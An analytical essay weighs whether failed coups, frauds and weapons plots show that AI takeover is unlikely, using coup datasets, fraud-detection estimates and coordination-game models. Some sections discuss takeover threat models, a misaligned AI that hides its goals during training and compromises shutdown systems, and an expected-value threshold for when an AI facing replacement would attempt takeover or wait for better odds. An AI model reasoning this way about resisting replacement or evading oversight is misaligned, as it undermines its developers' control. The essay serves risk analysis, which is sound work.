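# Why Well-Resourced Plots Fail, and What This Shows About AI Takeover

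## The argument from failed plots and the terms it needs

The argument from failed plots is a sceptical argument about AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems seize control of human society. It starts from past coups, terrorist weapons programmes and corporate frauds, which often collapsed even though the plotters had the money, knowledge and helpers they seemed to need. An *execution failure* is a collapse of this kind, in which a plot breaks down as the plotters carry it out.

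Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese sect with scientists among its members, killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it did not topple the government, and police arrested its leader within two months. Yoon Suk Yeol, then president of South Korea, declared martial law in December 2024 and used soldiers and police to blockade the National Assembly, but lawmakers got through and voted the measure down within hours (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Enron, a publicly traded American energy company, hid debts and inflated its profits for years, then went bankrupt in December 2001 after investors learned what its accounts had left out. All three had money, staff and expert advice, so their failures raise the question of what they lacked and whether an AI system would lack it too.

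### The argument and the opposing reading

In premises, the sceptical argument runs:

1. Capable, well-resourced plotters usually fail at execution.
2. They fail mainly for reasons other than lack of intelligence.
3. An AI system that tried to take over would face the same obstacles.
4. So greater intelligence alone would not make takeover likely.

Premise 2 has some support from outside the history of plots. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness also bring power, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQ scores, is not a major force in the world. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses an example from the Second World War. Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing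 helped the Allies win, but none of them gained much political power, because only governments could mobilise the resources that made their insights useful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise treat power, not intelligence, as what is at stake.

For premise 3, Understanding AI contrasts takeover with chess. Chess players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, but a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than the governments and companies it had to beat. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* compares the AI to a villain too frail to do anything physical without a machine or an accomplice, who must therefore persuade, bribe or blackmail a whole network of people.

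Even if all three premises are true, the argument also needs the stronger claim that the obstacles would stop a planner far more intelligent than any human. Plotters may fail for reasons other than a lack of intelligence by human standards, and such a planner might still have found a way through. Similarly, a man of normal strength may drown crossing a river because he has no boat, but it doesn't follow that no swimmer could have crossed.

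The conclusion is also compatible with AI systems trying to take over and losing. *The bullseye framework*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts this. It calls a failed attempt a "warning shot", after which people would monitor AI more closely and spend more on safety, making the next attempt harder. One commenter replies that somebody will then build a more capable system. The author answers that this matters only if capabilities grow faster than the defences.

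On the opposing reading, the plots failed because of human limits that an AI system would not share. One such limit is the need for other people's obedience. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that autocrats today can repress only as far as the people who carry out their orders are willing to go, and that an autocrat with AI would escape that limit. This example concerns a human ruler with obedient machines, so it does not settle whether the machines could manage without the ruler.

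Persuasion might have the same effect where people still have to take part. In a post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says he expects AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, and four of the speakers make the more general claim that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones. Altman's remark is a forecast, and the four speakers assume that people become predictable to a clever enough observer. Understanding AI doubts this because battles, elections and cultures may be too complex for anyone to predict or control, however clever. Much of the disagreement about premise 3 is over whether greater intelligence would make such prediction and control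 possible.

Exposure ruins many human plots, but it might come too late to stop an AI's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, that pretends to behave well during and after training. By the time anyone discovered the deception, the AI could have copied itself many times and compromised the systems designed to shut it down.

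Critics also dispute premise 1. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) points to the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the sixteenth century, who achieved their aims against much larger societies. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, calls the cases suggestive but says they prove nothing about AI.

### Two versions of the takeover threat model

A *takeover threat model* is a step-by-step account of how AI systems could gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Rohin Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build a powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe.

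*Clarifying AI X-risk*, a paper by safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, outlines an example. Its development model is a scaled-up version of existing methods, in which developers train a large neural network and then train it further on human feedback, with few fundamental innovations still to come. In its risk model, the system learns a goal that its designers did not intend, evaluates plans by how well they serve that goal, and seeks power because power helps. The system hides this from its developers, and important people fail to understand the warning signs. The outline gives some detail on why an AI would want power and why nobody would catch it, but almost none on how it would then overcome armies, companies and governments, which is the stage where failed plots are relevant.

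"Control" also needs defining. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three ways AI systems could disempower people. They might dominate humans by making them do what they otherwise would not, incapacitate them by taking away the means to build a decent life, or disenfranchise humanity by removing its say in how civilisation develops. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI power, and regards the case for expecting such power as speculative. Takeover in this sense is a much larger undertaking than a coup, which replaces some human rulers with others and leaves most of a country's institutions running.

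In one version of the threat model, AI systems get that much power by planning far better than any human. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest the word "supercapability" for this, because the argument requires only great skill at tasks that bring power, not a single quantity called intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known account is an example. As summarized in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Bostrom's system can manipulate human psychology, break into software across the world and make plans better than any human could imagine. It also avoids every takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop. If a planner had that last ability, it would wait instead of adding to the record of failures.

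The other version depends on the number of AIs. Software is easy to copy, so a very large population of AIs, each about as able as a human, could gain great collective power if its members cooperated. Bales and colleagues call this "supernumerosity", and Holden Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes essay that such a population could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people.

The sceptical argument's conclusion is about greater intelligence *alone*, so if the argument is sound, it counts against the superhuman planner but might not count against the large population of AIs. Hundreds of millions of extra workers are a resource, and the human plotters may have failed because they lacked willing workers. Grace offers a comparison that does count against the large population. Corporations already pool many human-level minds, pursue goals and seek power, yet they have not taken over the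 world. Grace considers the possible explanation that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in. If that explanation is right, it would not carry over to a population of AIs.

Many forecasts combine the two versions. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of one model, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also forecasts AIs that can outsmart humans and whose total cognitive capability far exceeds humanity's. The combination makes it harder to tell which of the two would give the AIs their advantage.

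AI systems might also gain power without seizing it. Bales and colleagues note that people may hand it over voluntarily because the systems are useful, as an army might hand over control of its drones. Such a handover requires no plot, so failed plots are poor evidence about it.

### Bottlenecks and the counterfactual test

Explaining why a plot failed requires terms for the obstacles that can stop it. A *cognitive bottleneck* is bad planning, false beliefs or poor judgement. A *logistical bottleneck* is a lack of time, materials, money, equipment or practical skill. A *social bottleneck* is the need for other people to join, obey, keep silent or be deceived.

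The *counterfactual test* helps to tell them apart. We ask whether the plot would have succeeded with better planning but the same people, materials and time. A better planner would often have dropped the project, but this doesn't count as success because it avoids the failure without achieving the aim.

Suppose a company wants a new kettle in shops within 26 weeks of starting work. A factory needs 12 weeks to make the mould for the casing, a laboratory then tests the finished kettle for safety, and the sales team needs 8 weeks to sign up shops. The manager allows 6 weeks for the safety tests and schedules the three steps one after another, for a total of 26 weeks. But the safety tests take 10 weeks, so the kettle arrives four weeks late. A better manager would have asked the laboratory, which knew how long they would take, and had the sales team sign up shops while they were under way. The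 work would then have taken 22 weeks, so the answer to the test is yes and the bottleneck was cognitive.

If the mould instead takes 20 weeks, because only one factory has the right machine, the whole job takes 38 weeks on the manager's original schedule, which is twelve too many. On the better schedule it takes 30, still four too many. Poor planning and the slow mould both contribute to the failure. The planning accounts for eight of the twelve weeks of delay, but the launch would have missed its date even with good planning, so the answer to the test is no. Anyone who studied only the manager's mistakes would wrongly conclude that better planning would have been enough.

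In a third case the mould again takes 12 weeks and the manager has the better schedule, but the chief engineer thinks the kettle is a mistake and refuses to sign the safety file. The laboratory will not start without it. Afterwards a colleague says the manager should have foreseen this, which makes a social obstacle look like a cognitive one. Foresight helps only if it opens up another course of action. If a second engineer has the authority to sign, a manager who expected the refusal could have saved the launch by going to him. If nobody else can sign, the launch will fail even if the manager foresees the refusal in the first week.

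The test holds people fixed in the sense that the engineer keeps her interests and opinions, but her reply can still vary with the request. Whether any approach would have persuaded her may therefore depend on who is doing the talking. Similarly, a failure that the best manager in the industry could not have prevented might have been preventable by a planner more capable than any human. The historical record gives evidence mostly about what human planners can do, since every planner in it was human.

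Grace applies a rough version of the test to a project that succeeded. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians. This is fair evidence that one more outstanding human mind cannot replace an industrial effort, but weaker evidence about a mind far more capable than von Neumann's, or about a million copies of him.

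### Which evidence bears on which premise

Premise 1 is that plotters *usually* fail, so it relies on the recorded cases being a fair sample of all plots. A *selection effect* is the distortion that results when they are not, for example because undiscovered frauds are never recorded.

Failed coups, terrorist weapons programmes and corporate frauds bear on premise 2. A coup needs soldiers and officials to join it, a weapons programme needs practical skill, and a fraud needs outsiders to keep believing a false account, so comparing the three can show whether the same kind of bottleneck recurs in very different plots. The link between secrecy and the number of participants also bears on premise 2, and it bears on premise 3 because copies of an AI system might keep secrets better or worse than people do.

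Premise 3 also depends on how AI agents behaved when they coordinated without permission in July 2026, and on whether AI labour could replace human accomplices. The step from the premises to the conclusion depends on how far better planning can overcome limits of time, material and information.

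## What a record of failures can and cannot show

The first premise of the sceptical argument, that capable and well-resourced plotters usually fail, is a claim about a rate. To check it we would need a list of every serious plot and how each one ended. No such list exists, and whether a plot appears on the lists we do have depends partly on how it ended.

Some plans never reach the record because the plotters judged them hopeless and gave up. Counting these as failures would lower the plotters' success rate. Other plans are missing because they worked and nobody noticed, and counting those would raise it. Selection also affects the recorded attempts, because the plotters chose when to act and will have tended to avoid bad moments.

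Which gap in the record matters most depends on the kind of plot. A successful coup changes who runs a country, so it can hardly stay secret, and the cases missing from the coup record are mostly plans that were never carried out. The fraud record lacks successes, because a successful fraud may never become public.

### The coup record since the 1940s

Several groups of political scientists keep lists of coups, and roughly half of the attempts in these lists failed. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the plotters who removed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev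 for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary. The obvious alternative is to judge success by whether the plotters achieved their aims, but those aims are hard to establish because coup leaders nearly always claim to be acting for democracy.

Small differences in how a coup is defined change who counts as a failed plotter. Powell and Thyne include civilian members of the government because some coups begin with civilians and fail when the army will not follow, as happened to Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, in 1962. A list of purely military coups would miss such failures and overstate the success rate. Powell and Thyne exclude leaders who seize extra powers while already in office, so their definition does not count Yoon's declaration of martial law in South Korea as a coup attempt.

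They also leave out plots and rumours. News organisations often miss these, and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. Leaving them out makes the list more reliable, but it also excludes everyone who planned a coup and decided against it, and everyone the police arrested before they could act.

In *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, Marshall and Marshall (2016) set a stricter test of success, requiring the new leader to exercise effective authority for at least a month. They do list plots, both those that governments thwarted and those that governments merely alleged. They are confident that their list of successful coups is complete, less confident about failed attempts, and least confident about plots. If failed attempts go unrecorded more often than successful ones, the true success rate is somewhat lower than the recorded rate.

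The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a larger list kept at the University of Illinois, illustrates how much the success rate depends on how we count plots. It covers 1945 to early 2026 and contains 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% if we leave out the conspiracies and 41% if we count them all as failures. It would be much lower still if we could include every plan that officers discussed and abandoned without being found out, but there is no obvious point at which idle complaint becomes a plot worth counting.

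The totals also depend on editorial decisions. In 2025 the Cline Center added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had considered and discarded, and in 2026 it added 47 more from another dataset. Powell and Thyne still update their list. After provisionally entering an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they warned that substantial revisions were coming.

A lack of resources does not obviously explain the failures. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies who led 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 and finds that soldiers led most of them, with high-ranking officers as the largest group. Many of these plotters therefore started with rank and with men under their command. About half of them still failed, which is a high rate for people in that position but not high enough to say that they usually fail.

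### Why the success rate might say nothing about governments

Coups succeed at similar rates in very different places. In Powell and Thyne's figures, the success rate was 52% in Africa, 48% in the Americas, 56% in Asia and 46% in the Middle East. Europe's was 33%, but on only 12 attempts. Coup attempts have also become much rarer since the 1960s, without a matching change in the share that succeed. If governments had simply become better at defeating coups, we might have expected that share to fall.

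*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that coups are not a random sample of all the coups that might have happened, because plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. The success rate therefore measures how good the odds must be before plotters will take that risk, rather than the strength of the governments they attack.

Mountaineering works in a similar way. Suppose climbers on an easy mountain and a hard one all stay in camp until the weather gives them an even chance of reaching the top. Half the attempts on each mountain will succeed. The hard mountain has fewer suitable days, so climbers attempt it less often, but anyone who looked only at the success rates would think the two were equally difficult.

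We can work out how good the odds must be. Let V be the value to the plotter of succeeding, F the value of failing and S the value of not acting, and let p be the probability that the plot succeeds. Acting is then worth pV + (1 − p)F on average, and the plotter does better by acting if

pV + (1 − p)F > S.

Subtracting F from both sides gives p(V − F) > S − F, and therefore

p > (S − F) / (V − F).

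This assumes that success is better than not acting and that not acting is better than failure. Suppose success is worth 100 to a general and failure is worth 0. If not acting is worth 50 because the general has a comfortable post, the threshold is 0.5. If not acting is worth only 10 because the general expects to lose the post soon, the threshold is 0.1. The threshold depends on the ratio of S − F, which the plotter stands to lose, to V − S, which the plotter stands to gain, and it is one half when the two are equal.

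Suppose a government grows stronger. Plots will have an even chance of success less often, so there will be fewer attempts, but each attempt will still have an even chance. Or suppose the government punishes failed plotters more harshly, so that F falls from 0 to −100 while the general's comfortable post is still worth 50. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. There will again be fewer attempts, but a larger share will succeed, even though the government is no easier to overthrow.

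In Capozza's model, the probability of success comes from a *coordination game*, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. The players are members of the elite, whose influence comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power. Numbers alone add nothing. Because the winners purge the losers, undecided members have reason to take a side before the outcome is clear. A fearsome reputation can therefore help the plotters, but only up to a point, because people don't want to join a junta that may later turn on its supporters.

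Capozza adds that success rates are highest for the plotters with the least firepower. This may be because weakly armed plotters have more to lose and so wait for better odds. If firepower decided coups and plotters acted at random times, we would expect the best-armed plotters to succeed most often.

### When the success rate and the threshold differ

The threshold is the lowest probability of success that plotters will accept, while the success rate is an average over all the probabilities they did accept. The two are equal only if plotters always act exactly at the threshold. If their chances rise slowly from 0.48 to 0.49 to 0.5, and they act at 0.5, then half of such attempts will succeed. But a lost war might raise their chances from 0.2 to 0.9 within days, and plotters who needed only 0.5 would then act at 0.9. If half of all attempts happened at 0.5 and half at 0.9, the success rate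 would be 0.7, well above the threshold.

Plotters' success rate can be much higher than the lowest chance of success they would accept. Suppose opportunities arrive one at a time, every probability of success between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and plotters take the first opportunity above their threshold t. The average probability of success among attempts is then halfway between t and 1, or (1 + t)/2. A threshold of 0.5 gives a success rate of 75%, and a threshold of 0.1 gives 55%, which is close to the historical record. So a success rate near one half fits reckless plotters who take almost any opportunity about as well as it fits cautious plotters who wait for even odds and then act at once.

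Plotters can also misjudge their chances. If they think they have a 70% chance and really have 50%, the success rate will be lower than the threshold they meant to apply. Overconfidence therefore lowers the success rate, while sudden opportunities raise it. We cannot separate the two effects because the coup lists do not contain the plotters' estimates.

The success rate has also varied. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 coup attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. This could be luck, since 18 attempts at even odds would produce 12 or more successes about 12% of the time, or it could be a real change.

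Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, start from the same pattern of fewer attempts and a fairly stable success rate. They suggest that attempts may have fallen because governments are stronger, because people have less to gain from overthrowing them, or because plotters' information and means of coordination have changed. Their model separates how desirable a coup is from how feasible it is. An attempt begins whenever its supporters would, on average, gain from a change of government, however strong the government is. Each potential participant then receives a private, imperfect signal of the government's strength and joins if the government looks weak enough. The coup succeeds if the share of people who join at least equals the government's strength, measured on the same scale.

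The threshold formula also applies here, but to the decision to join the coup. Someone who gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails should join only if the probability of success is above k/(b + k), which is the earlier formula with V = b, F = −k and S = 0. But the attempt happens whether or not conditions are favorable, so in this model a stronger government does defeat a larger share of coups.

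Whether we can learn anything about governments from success rates therefore depends on how freely plotters can choose when to act. In Capozza's model they choose freely, while in Baker and colleagues' they have almost no choice. Real plotters are probably somewhere in between, since some can wait for years while others must act before an arrest or a transfer. Capozza's claim that we can learn nothing about governments from the rate seems too strong, but he is right that the share of attempts that fail does not directly measure how hard it is to seize power.

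### The threshold for an AI system

The same calculation applies to an AI system that has goals of its own and weighs its chances of achieving them. Suppose its developers plan to replace it with a new model that has different goals. Not acting is then worth little to the system, perhaps hardly more than trying and failing, so it might act even when its odds are very poor. With V = 100, F = 0 and S = 10, it would act whenever its chance of success was above one in ten. If it acted as soon as its chance reached that level, nine out of ten such attempts would fail.

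A system that expects to stay in use might do better to wait, because S then includes the value of being able to act later, when it may have more access or people may trust it more. If this makes S equal to 90, the system will act only when its chance of success is above 0.9, and at most one attempt in ten will fail. Bostrom's superhuman planner is the extreme case of a system that waits for good odds.

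The two systems could be equally capable and face the same defences, but someone who counted only the outcomes would conclude that the first was incompetent and the second formidable. A series of failed attempts by systems that were about to be retired would therefore be weak evidence that a patient system would fail. Years without an attempt also wouldn't show that no system wanted to make one.

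If developers make not acting more attractive to a system, for example by assuring it that they will not delete it, they should see fewer attempts, but the remaining attempts should be more likely to succeed. That may well be worthwhile, and a rising success rate would not prove that the policy had failed. This assumes that the system has fairly stable goals and can estimate its chances. A system that badly overestimated its chances might act early and fail, however much it had to gain by waiting.

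### Frauds that nobody discovers

Successful frauds are hard to count because nobody has seen them. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates their number from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen also audited about a fifth of all large listed companies in the United States. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who were anxious not to miss anything. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also had reason to look harder at these companies. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so its clients had no reason to behave more honestly beforehand.

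Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny of those clients exposed all their fraud. If both assumptions hold, dividing the rate of discovered fraud at the other companies by the rate at Andersen's former clients gives the share of fraud that comes to light under ordinary scrutiny.

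Suppose, with invented figures, that fraud comes to light at 9 in every 100 former Andersen clients and at 3 in every 100 other companies, and that fraud was equally common in both groups. If the extra scrutiny of the former Andersen clients caught every fraud, ordinary scrutiny caught 3 out of 9, or a third. But if 12 in every 100 companies in each group were committing fraud, ordinary scrutiny caught only 3 out of 12, or a quarter. Any fraud that the extra scrutiny missed makes the true detection rate lower than the estimate, which is why Dyck and colleagues treat the estimate as an upper bound. The Enron scandal probably made everyone more watchful, including the other companies' auditors, which also raises the estimate.

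Dyck and colleagues ran the comparison on four measures of misconduct. The estimated detection rate was 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 34% for companies that had to correct more than clerical errors in their accounts, 47% for securities fraud lawsuits and 52% for enforcement cases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. New auditors are most likely to have found everything on the first two measures, so they pooled those to get 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light in lawsuits. Dividing that by 0.33 gives their main result, that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year, with an interval from 7% to 14%.

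The last step is open to question because it applies a detection rate from accounting misconduct to lawsuits that also cover other kinds of deception. Using the lawsuits' own rate of 47% would give about 7%. Dyck and colleagues consider 47% too high, because a new auditor is unlikely to uncover deception such as secret price fixing, so they prefer the lower rate. That is reasonable, but the 10% then depends on a judgement about which rate to trust.

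"Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because the lawsuits ended in settlements and no court established that anyone had meant to deceive. Dyck and colleagues tried to exclude frivolous cases, partly by setting a minimum settlement of $3 million. But if the suspicion around Andersen led to accusations against honest companies, or to corrections that other auditors would not have demanded, the count for Andersen's clients is too high. The true detection rate could then be above one third, and the estimate would no longer be an upper bound.

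Auditors exposed only 21 of the frauds in the sample. When Dyck and colleagues left out communications and transport companies, which were unusually common among Andersen's clients, the detection rate based on these frauds doubled from 29% to 59%, and they could no longer rule out that the two groups were the same. The rate based on corrected accounts, which rests on 168 cases, was much more stable, staying between 30% and 40% whichever industry or region they removed.

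Dyck and colleagues also checked whether Andersen had attracted dishonest clients. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000, its clients looked no worse than other companies. From 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups again showed no statistically significant difference. Most of the estimates they collect from other researchers put the share of companies committing fraud or misrepresenting their results between 10% and 18%, so their own estimate is at the low end. But the data end in 2005, soon after Congress tightened the rules on company accounts, and the rates may be different today.

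Even at the highest of the four detection rates, 52%, almost half of frauds would stay hidden, and the best estimate is that two thirds do. So the frauds that became famous by collapsing are a poor guide to how often fraud works. An undetected fraud may still come out later, as it did at the Japanese company Olympus, which hid a large loss for about 20 years. A fraud can also succeed by staying hidden, while an AI takeover would have to come into the open at some point. The estimate is therefore more relevant to the stage at which an AI system conceals its aims than to the stage at which it must overcome resistance.

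### Causes of failure

These figures give the first premise little support. Better figures would not help much, because a failure rate depends on what the plotters had to lose, how freely they could choose when to act, and how closely others were watching them. All three could be very different for an AI system.

Plots we have never heard of matter less when we study why a particular plot failed. If reliable testimony shows that a coup collapsed because soldiers refused an order, other plots don't change that. We can then ask whether an AI system would have needed the soldiers, and whether a better plan could have changed their minds.

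Selection still affects which causes of failure we see. Plotters who foresee a fatal obstacle tend to give up, so the obstacles that stop actual attempts are disproportionately ones the plotters overlooked or underrated. The record therefore makes bad judgement look like a more common cause than it is, and leaves out material and social obstacles so obvious that nobody tried to get past them. A simple tally of causes would exaggerate how much a better planner could achieve.

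A failed plot does not prove that the plotters judged badly. Plotters who correctly estimate their chances at one half and act will fail half the time, and afterwards it will be easy to find something they should have done differently. One safeguard is to compare failed plots with successful ones. If successful plotters were just as careless about secrecy or just as late in moving their troops, carelessness or delay is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the failures.

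## Failed coups: persuading soldiers and officials to join

Coup plotters depend on other people more visibly than most plotters do. A defence minister may formally command a million soldiers, but on the day of a coup those soldiers, few of whom knew of the plan, must decide whose orders to follow. The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of coups around this decision in *Seizing Power* (2014).

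Singh rejects the older views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or an election among people with guns, which the more popular side wins. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) gives Singh's reasons. Both sides want to rule the country without ruining it in a civil war, so they avoid using all their force and usually surrender or flee once they seem to be losing. As for popularity, most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They thought of their own interests and their soldiers' safety, so they joined whichever side was more likely to win.

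Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing". A review on the political science site Good Authority quotes this definition.

### Two officers and two stable outcomes

Suppose two officers each command a regiment in the capital, and each must decide whether to join a coup without knowing what the other will do. The first wants the coup to succeed and the second wants it to fail, but both dread ending up on opposite sides, because their soldiers would then have to fight each other. Each cell in this table shows what the outcome is worth to the first officer, then to the second, using invented values.

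| | Second officer joins | Second officer stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| **First officer joins** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First officer stays loyal** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both join, neither gains by switching alone, since the first officer would drop from 3 to 0 and the second from 2 to 0. The same is true if both stay loyal. Both outcomes are stable, and we can't tell from the payoffs which will happen. Game theorists call this pattern the "battle of the sexes". The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that Singh uses it too.

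Each officer's choice depends on what he expects the other to do, so their expectations can be self-fulfilling. Let q be the probability the second officer assigns to the first joining. Joining is then worth 2q to him on average and staying loyal is worth 3(1 − q), so he does better by joining if q is above 3/5. By the same calculation, the first officer does better by joining if he thinks the chance that the second will join is above 2/5. If each thinks the other is 70% likely to join, both join, including the one who wanted the coup to fail. If each puts the chance at 30%, both stay loyal, including the one who wanted it to succeed.

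Preferences still matter because they set the threshold. If a loyal outcome were worth 9 to the second officer instead of 3, he would need to be about 82% sure that the other man would join before joining himself.

The game also explains why radio stations have mattered so much in coups. An officer who hears a claim in private does not know who else has heard it. When he hears it on the radio, he knows that the other officers have heard it too, and that they know he has. Plotters have used broadcasts to suggest that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". Even if the claim is false at first, it can come true because officers believe it.

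### Singh's evidence and its critics

Singh collected every coup attempt he could identify between 1950 and 2000. He studied eight in depth, seven in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and one in the Soviet Union. In the larger dataset, coups were more likely to succeed when their leaders held higher ranks and when earlier coups in the same country had succeeded. Both findings fit the theory, since officers more readily believe a general who says the army is with him, and a past success makes another seem possible.

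These correlations also fit other theories. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that generals may succeed more often because they have more troops and weapons. Capozza's finding that weakly armed plotters succeed most often counts somewhat against this. Rabinowitz doubts the second correlation because officers could blame earlier failures on the plotters' incompetence, especially if they respect the new leader.

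One of the Ghanaian cases only partly fits Singh's theory. In 1967, junior officers rose against the ruling military council and took control of the news. Singh argues that the resulting "fog of coup" discouraged senior officers from opposing them and nearly let them succeed. But the attempt ended when loyal middle-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging. The senior officers waited to see who would win, as the theory predicts, but the officers who made the arrests apparently did not.

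Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from one country, and that starting in 1950 leaves out important coups in Europe, China and Japan. Two of these suggest that ideology matters more than Singh allows. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers occupied much of central Tokyo with more than a thousand soldiers. The army's leaders were divided, and some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Officers who thought he was divine could not keep supporting the rebels, whatever their colleagues did.

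Suppose the second officer in the table is such an officer and would rather resist alone than join, so that staying loyal is worth 2.5 to him even if the first officer joins. He now does better by staying loyal whatever he expects the first officer to do, and if the first officer knows this, he stays loyal too. The only stable outcome is that both stay loyal, and changing the second officer's expectations would not alter it. Singh's theory therefore works best where most officers would accept either side. How many would do so varies between countries, which is why Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, argues that any such model should start from the society. A country used to bloodless coups needs a different analysis from one like Chile in 1973, where a coup broke with a long record of democratic government.

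### Moscow, August 1991

The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 already ran most of the country. They included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence and interior ministers and the head of the KGB, the security service. They confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday villa in Crimea, announced a state of emergency on 19 August and sent tanks into Moscow. According to Singh, all the senior military officers supported the coup, so its failure is hard to explain if rank and firepower decide coups.

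Their main opponent was Boris Yeltsin, who had won the Russian republic's presidential election that June. Yeltsin denounced the coup from the Russian parliament building while crowds gathered outside. In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, Yeltsin's supporters then spread the message, much of it misinformation, that the plotters were feeble old men without support and that officers and soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters came to believe that their troops would not obey. They called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, the coup collapsed on 21 August, and Gorbachev returned to Moscow.

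The plotters wrongly assumed at first that holding the top offices would be enough. Later they doubted that their orders would be obeyed, and it is harder to say whether they were wrong about that too. Officers of Alpha, a KGB special unit, said afterwards that they had refused to storm the building. That may be true, but by then the coup had failed and everyone had a reason to claim to have resisted it.

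The counterfactual test depends on whether the troops would have obeyed. If they would have, the plotters gave up because of a false belief that their opponents had encouraged, and the bottleneck was cognitive. If the troops would have refused, the plotters judged correctly at the end, and the bottleneck was social. Of the three failures discussed here, this is the one whose outcome better judgement could most plausibly have changed. But even after a successful attack on one building, the plotters might still have been unable to govern a union that several republics were already trying to leave.

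### Turkey, July 2016

The Turkish plotters had less support within the state. They were a faction of the armed forces that included some generals. The government blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, who denied involvement. On the evening of 15 July 2016, the plotters sent out tanks and fighter aircraft, closed bridges in Istanbul and captured the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar. Soldiers occupied the state broadcaster, where a presenter read a statement that the military had taken power. During the night, soldiers entered the offices of CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*.

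The rest of the army did not follow. Akar refused to endorse the coup even though his captors threatened him, and the general commanding the First Army in Istanbul publicly condemned it. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whom the plotters had failed to kill or capture, appealed to the public in a video call that a news channel broadcast. All the major opposition parties rejected the coup, and crowds surrounded the tanks. By morning soldiers were surrendering. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters.

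Both reviewers use the Turkish case against Singh. The plotters controlled a national broadcaster and still lost, and Orbach thinks a single broadcast can no longer make a coup look complete in a country with many channels and social media. He also thinks Singh should reconsider the claim that street protests do not matter. Singh can partly answer the objection about broadcasts, because in his theory the content of the message matters as well as control of the station. Rabinowitz mentions Singh's example of Hugo Chávez, whose coup attempt in Venezuela had wide support but, on Singh's account, failed because of a garbled message. But any message can be called bad after a coup has failed, so unless someone can tell good messages from bad ones beforehand, no failed broadcast could count against the theory.

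The case still fits the broader idea of a coordination game fairly well. Officers who had not chosen a side saw the president alive and free, heard senior commanders reject the coup, and learned that the opposition had rejected it too. Each of these made other officers more likely to stay loyal too.

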